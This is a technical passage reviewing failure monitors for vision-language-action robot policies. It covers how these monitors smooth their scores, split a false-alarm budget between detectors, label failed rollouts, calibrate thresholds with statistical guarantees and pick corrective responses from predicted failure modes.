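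The action score is smoothed with an exponentially weighted moving average that gives the latest disagreement a weight of only 0.1. After a lasting change in disagreement, the score therefore takes seven inferences to move more than halfway to its new level.

Seligmann and colleagues observed that the smoothed action score did well on tasks where the robot made rapid, jerky motions. The unsmoothed feature score tended to do better where the policy endlessly repeated a failed attempt or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the scene. This is almost the opposite of the usual rule, which is that the smoothed score should be better at detecting gradual failures and the unsmoothed one at detecting abrupt failures.

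A likely explanation is that jerky motion involves repeated replanning, which the smoothed score adds up, while a looping robot is in an unfamiliar state at every step. If so, what the score measures matters more here than whether it accumulates past steps. But this is based on general impressions of the tasks rather than counts by failure type.

Combining the action and feature scores didn't always help. On a simulated benchmark with X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter VLA, the combination had the best trade-off between precision and early alarms, but the action score alone separated failures from successes slightly better. With π0.5, the action score alone was slightly better on both measures. On a real kitchen task with π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.99 for the action score, 0.74 for the combination and 0.62 for the feature score.

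VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each inference, but Seligmann and colleagues note that it can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. Catching those failures would require another detector, such as a vision-language model, which would add false alarms of its own.

### Dividing a false-alarm budget

Under an either-detector rule, false alarms can add up. If A is a false alarm from the detector for abrupt failures and G is one from the detector for gradual failures, then

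P(A or G) ≤ P(A) + P(G)

Two detectors with a 5% target each could therefore interrupt up to 10% of successful rollouts. To keep the total at or below 5%, engineers can set targets of 4% for the abrupt detector and 1% for the gradual one. This limit holds however the two detectors' errors are related. If the errors were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or 4.96%, just under the limit.

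A small target needs many successful rollouts for calibration. For a target α, the minimum is 1/α − 1:

| False-alarm target | Successful rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 4% | 24 |
| 2.5% | 39 |
| 1% | 99 |

Both detectors can use the same rollouts, so a split of 4% and 1% needs 99 successful rollouts and an equal split needs 39. Agia and colleagues had 50 for each simulated task, which would be enough for the equal split but not the uneven one.

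With 99 rollouts, the 1% threshold is the highest score. One unusual successful rollout, such as one in which someone blocked the camera for a few seconds, could raise the threshold so far that the detector misses most stalls.

Engineers with fewer rollouts could combine the scores before calibration. They would divide the abrupt score a_t and the gradual score g_t by typical values c_a and c_g from other successful rollouts, and record the highest result in each calibration rollout:

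D = max over t of max(a_t / c_a, g_t / c_g)

A single threshold on D needs only 19 successes for a 5% target. Choosing a smaller c_a would give the abrupt detector a larger share of the false alarms. The engineers wouldn't know the exact shares, but the guarantee for the total would still hold.

### Which detector should get more of the budget

The right split depends on how much a lower threshold would improve each detector. In the earlier example, a rollout lasts 100 steps and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The abrupt detector uses a single-step threshold to catch a one-step jump of 4, and the gradual detector uses a running sum to catch a lasting shift of 0.5.

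| False-alarm target | Abrupt detector, chance of catching the jump | Gradual detector, approximate steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 52 |
| 4% | 74% | 41 |

Giving the abrupt detector 4% instead of 1% raises its chance of catching the jump by 13 percentage points, but the gradual detector then needs about 11 more steps, or just over 4 seconds at 400 milliseconds per step. The better detection is worth the delay if a stalled arm has 30 seconds left, but if an arm is drifting towards a cabinet and will hit it in three seconds, the delay makes it too late to stop the arm.

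The abrupt detector catches a jump of 6 about 99% of the time with a 1% false-alarm target, and hardly more often with a 4% target. In that case, the gradual detector should get the larger share of the allowed false alarms, since a larger share would barely improve the abrupt one.

Giving abrupt failures more of the budget also makes sense only if the alarm can still prevent harm. If a dropped mug hits the floor before the next inference, detecting more drops won't prevent any damage. A split of 4% and 1% is therefore reasonable for a robot whose dangerous failures give a brief warning and whose stalls only waste time.

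### ActProbe's two paths

ActProbe puts memory and a quick response into one learned score. At each inference, Huang and colleagues give it three numbers: the disagreement between the last two action chunks, the size of the commanded motions and the share of the time limit that has passed. A recurrent network called an LSTM uses these inputs, x_t, to update a stored summary of the rollout, h_t. A small network then reads the summary together with the latest inputs and outputs a probability of failure:

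h_t = LSTM(x_t, h_{t−1})

p_t = σ(MLP(h_t, x_t))

The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The recurrent path through h_t is meant to recognise drift that builds up over many steps. The direct path passes x_t straight to the output so that a sudden change doesn't get lost in the summary. The task description sets the initial state of the memory, so the same disagreement can count differently in different tasks.

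The first alarm comes at the same moment as with a single-step threshold on p_t, so all the memory of earlier steps is in the score.

Huang and colleagues tested the paths separately with π0.5 on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They trained on 24 tasks and held out seven. They measured disagreement by mean squared error. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout.

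| Version | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| Memory only | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Memory and direct path | 69.7 | 72.1 |

Memory alone helped on familiar tasks but not on unfamiliar ones. In the same experiment with two other measures of disagreement, adding memory without the direct path lowered the AUROC in three of four comparisons. The version with both paths beat the next best version by 0.6 to 3.0 points in all six comparisons. That is fairly consistent evidence for combining the paths, although with seven unfamiliar tasks a difference of one or two points could be chance.

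Huang and colleagues don't split their results by failure type, so the experiment doesn't show that the recurrent path catches gradual failures and the direct path catches abrupt ones. The measure also covers only the first quarter of the rollout. In the LIBERO-10 data of Podolinsky and colleagues, most kinds of failure began later than that on average. If RoboCasa is similar, the measure mainly tests whether a monitor can recognise a risky start.

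Across nine test settings, ActProbe's average AUROC for the first quarter was 75.8%, 4.6 points higher than that of SAFE-MLP, the best rival. The lead grew to 9.0 points on unfamiliar tasks. Huang and colleagues also claim that the alarms come before a failure is visible. Podolinsky and colleagues point out that the evaluation does not test this claim systematically, because it measures alarm times relative to the length of the rollout and does not mark when failures begin.

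None of the monitors tested on a real robot was reliable. Huang and colleagues ran ActProbe, without retraining, on a humanoid that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 rollouts, about the same as a coin toss, while SAFE-MLP was right in 5 and a simplified STAC in 1. One in 24 is far below chance, so thresholds from the simulator probably didn't suit the real robot.

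### How SAFE accumulates evidence

The two versions of the monitor in *SAFE* handle earlier evidence of failure differently. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so if the gripper misses the mug and then picks it up, the total still includes the miss. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network to update a single score, which can fall after the gripper picks up the mug.

In simulation, SAFE-LSTM's learned memory had no clear advantage over SAFE-MLP's plain addition. Averaged over four settings, SAFE-LSTM had an AUROC of 82.3% on familiar tasks and 77.0% on unfamiliar ones. SAFE-MLP reached 81.4% and 78.0%, and it was ahead on unfamiliar tasks in three of the four settings.

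Both versions learn from the outcome of the whole rollout, so every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure in training. In SAFE-MLP this gives the earliest steps by far the most weight. For a failed rollout of T steps, the training loss is the sum of t − s_t over all steps, where s_t is the running total. The value v_i of step i is part of every later total, so the loss can be rewritten as

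Σ (T − i + 1)(1 − v_i), summed over i = 1, …, T

The first step has a weight of T and the last a weight of 1. If a mug falls at step 80 of a 100-step rollout, the first step, when nothing has gone wrong yet, counts almost five times as much in training as the step with the drop. This may be one reason SAFE-MLP sometimes raises alarms almost as soon as the robot starts to move.

### Labels for the steps of a failed rollout

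Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that labelling every step of a failed rollout as failure mislabels the normal actions before the failure begins. In their example, a robot grasps a carrot correctly but fails to put it in a bowl. A monitor trained on such labels learns to treat a good grasp as a sign of failure.

Their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, also needs only the outcome of each rollout, but it uses the outcome differently. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, the training applies a penalty unless the highest score in the failed one is greater by at least a margin m:

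penalty = max(0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful)

If m is 0.5 and the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. Training requires a high score somewhere in the failed rollout, but not at any particular point.

Another penalty compares steps within the failed rollout. It treats the sharpest rise in the score as the estimated onset of failure and requires the average score to be higher after that point than before it. Park and colleagues report that alarms were close to the marked onsets and that balanced accuracy improved by up to 11.7% over the strongest comparable classifier.

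Looking for the sharpest rise in the score works better for an abrupt failure, such as a drop, than for a slow drift. If the score climbs slightly at every step, noise may determine the estimated onset. But training the score to be low before one point and high after it could make the score change abruptly even when the failure is gradual. A single-step threshold would then work for both kinds of failure.

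In their work on Tri-Info, Yang and colleagues defend labelling every step of a rollout. They argue that the onset of failure is often ambiguous, because two grasps can look identical and differ by less than a millimetre, yet only one holds. Labelling every step also trains the score to rise as early as possible.

Tri-Info runs a separate recurrent network on each of three signals and combines their outputs. The signals measure how varied the actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions match changes in the scene. The variety of actions falls sharply when the robot freezes and rises sharply when it abandons its goal and moves erratically. The match between its actions and the scene weakens when it carries on as if holding an object it never grasped. The combination can therefore give some indication of the kind of failure as well as an alarm.

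Yang and colleagues tested eight candidate signals one at a time. A classifier that used only the current value reached an average balanced accuracy of 65 to 75%, depending on the signal, while recurrent networks reached 72 to 77%. The classifier without memory was a logistic regression, which with a single input can treat either high or low values as a sign of failure, but not both. Freezing lowers the variety of actions and erratic motion raises it, so part of the improvement may come from the recurrent networks' ability to flag both extremes rather than from memory.

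VLA-TuG is trained with every step before the onset labelled as failure, and it gives early alarms on familiar tasks. This makes it less convincing to argue, as Park and colleagues do, that those steps are mislabelled.

The best labels depend on whether the alarm should detect a drop as it happens or predict it. For detection, a monitor needs to learn the difference between the moments before and after the drop. A monitor that predicts drops has to learn from steps that still look normal, so it may learn which tasks are difficult and raise an alarm at the start of every difficult one.

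### A joint guarantee on false alarms and early detection

To limit missed failures as well as false alarms, Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate VLA-TuG on both successes and failures, using a statistical method called Learn-then-Test. The engineers choose a maximum false-alarm rate α, a minimum early detection rate β and an allowed risk of error δ. The procedure tests candidate thresholds h and keeps a set of them such that

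P(FPR(h) ≤ α and TPR_early(h) ≥ β for every h in the set) ≥ 1 − δ

From this set, VLA-TuG uses the threshold with the highest early detection rate.

Suppose engineers want at most 10% false alarms and at least 50% early detection, and accept a 5% risk of approving a threshold that misses either target. They have 100 successes and 100 failures with marked onsets. One candidate threshold gives 4 false alarms and 60 early detections. If its true false-alarm rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer false alarms would be 2.4%. If its true early detection rate were 50%, the chance of seeing 60 or more early detections would be 2.8%. Both chances are below 5%, so the threshold passes. Testing many thresholds requires a correction, because it makes a bad threshold more likely to pass by luck.

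If no threshold passes, the set is empty and the procedure abstains. This can happen when there is too little data. With fewer than 29 successes, even having no false alarms couldn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10% at this level of risk.

A monitor can also miss the two targets in the example because its score is too weak. On unfamiliar LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG caught 35% of failures early with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also reduce early detection, so no threshold could meet both targets.

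VLA-TuG met both targets in every certified run on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0 to 21% of runs for the rival methods. The comparison somewhat favours VLA-TuG, because it excludes runs where VLA-TuG abstained because the calibration data looked poor. The formal guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar tasks, so the 86% may not hold outside these tests.

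A joint guarantee also says something about how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of rollouts fail, the share of alarms that are correct is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With the targets above and a failure rate of 20%, at least 56% of alarms are correct in the long run. Podolinsky and colleagues also give a bound of this kind, so that operators know how far to trust an alarm.

For a robot with both kinds of failure, the main weakness is that β covers all failures together. A monitor could reach 50% by catching every stall and missing every drop. Engineers could set a separate target for each kind, but they would need enough failures of each. The π0.5 data from LIBERO-10 contain only 20 object displacements. To certify a 50% early detection rate for those at 5% risk, the monitor would have to catch at least 15 of the 20 early, and none of them could be used in training.

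### Choosing a response from the failure mode

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten failure modes is coming. It uses a single recurrent network, whose memory feeds one output for the failure score and another for the probability of each mode. Top-3 accuracy is the share of failures whose true mode is among the three rated most probable. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG's top-3 accuracy was up to 44% higher than that of a baseline based on the most common modes.

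Podolinsky and colleagues want to use the mode to choose a correction. A simple scheme could have three responses:

- Stop when the arm is about to knock something over or drop it, because continuing could cause damage.
- Retry after a missed grasp, by opening the gripper, backing away and approaching again.
- Hand over to a person or another policy when the arm is heading for the wrong object or has stalled repeatedly, because the same policy would probably repeat the mistake.

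A top-3 prediction may not be enough to choose between them, since the three modes could call for three different responses. Choosing the response for the most probable mode can also be dangerous. Suppose the monitor gives a 50% chance of a missed grasp, 30% of a stall and 20% of knocking over a glass. A retry costs 1 unit of harm or lost time after a missed grasp, 2 during a stall and 20 if it breaks the glass. Its expected cost is

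0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.1

If stopping always carries a penalty of 3, the robot should stop, even though a missed grasp is the most likely failure. If the object is a plastic cup and the penalty for knocking it over is only 2, the expected penalty for a retry falls to 1.5, and the robot should try again.

VLA-TuG uses the mode only after the alarm. Engineers could also use it to set the alarm threshold, lower for a likely drop than for a likely stall. That would bring back two sources of false alarms within a single network, and the engineers would have to divide the false-alarm budget between them.
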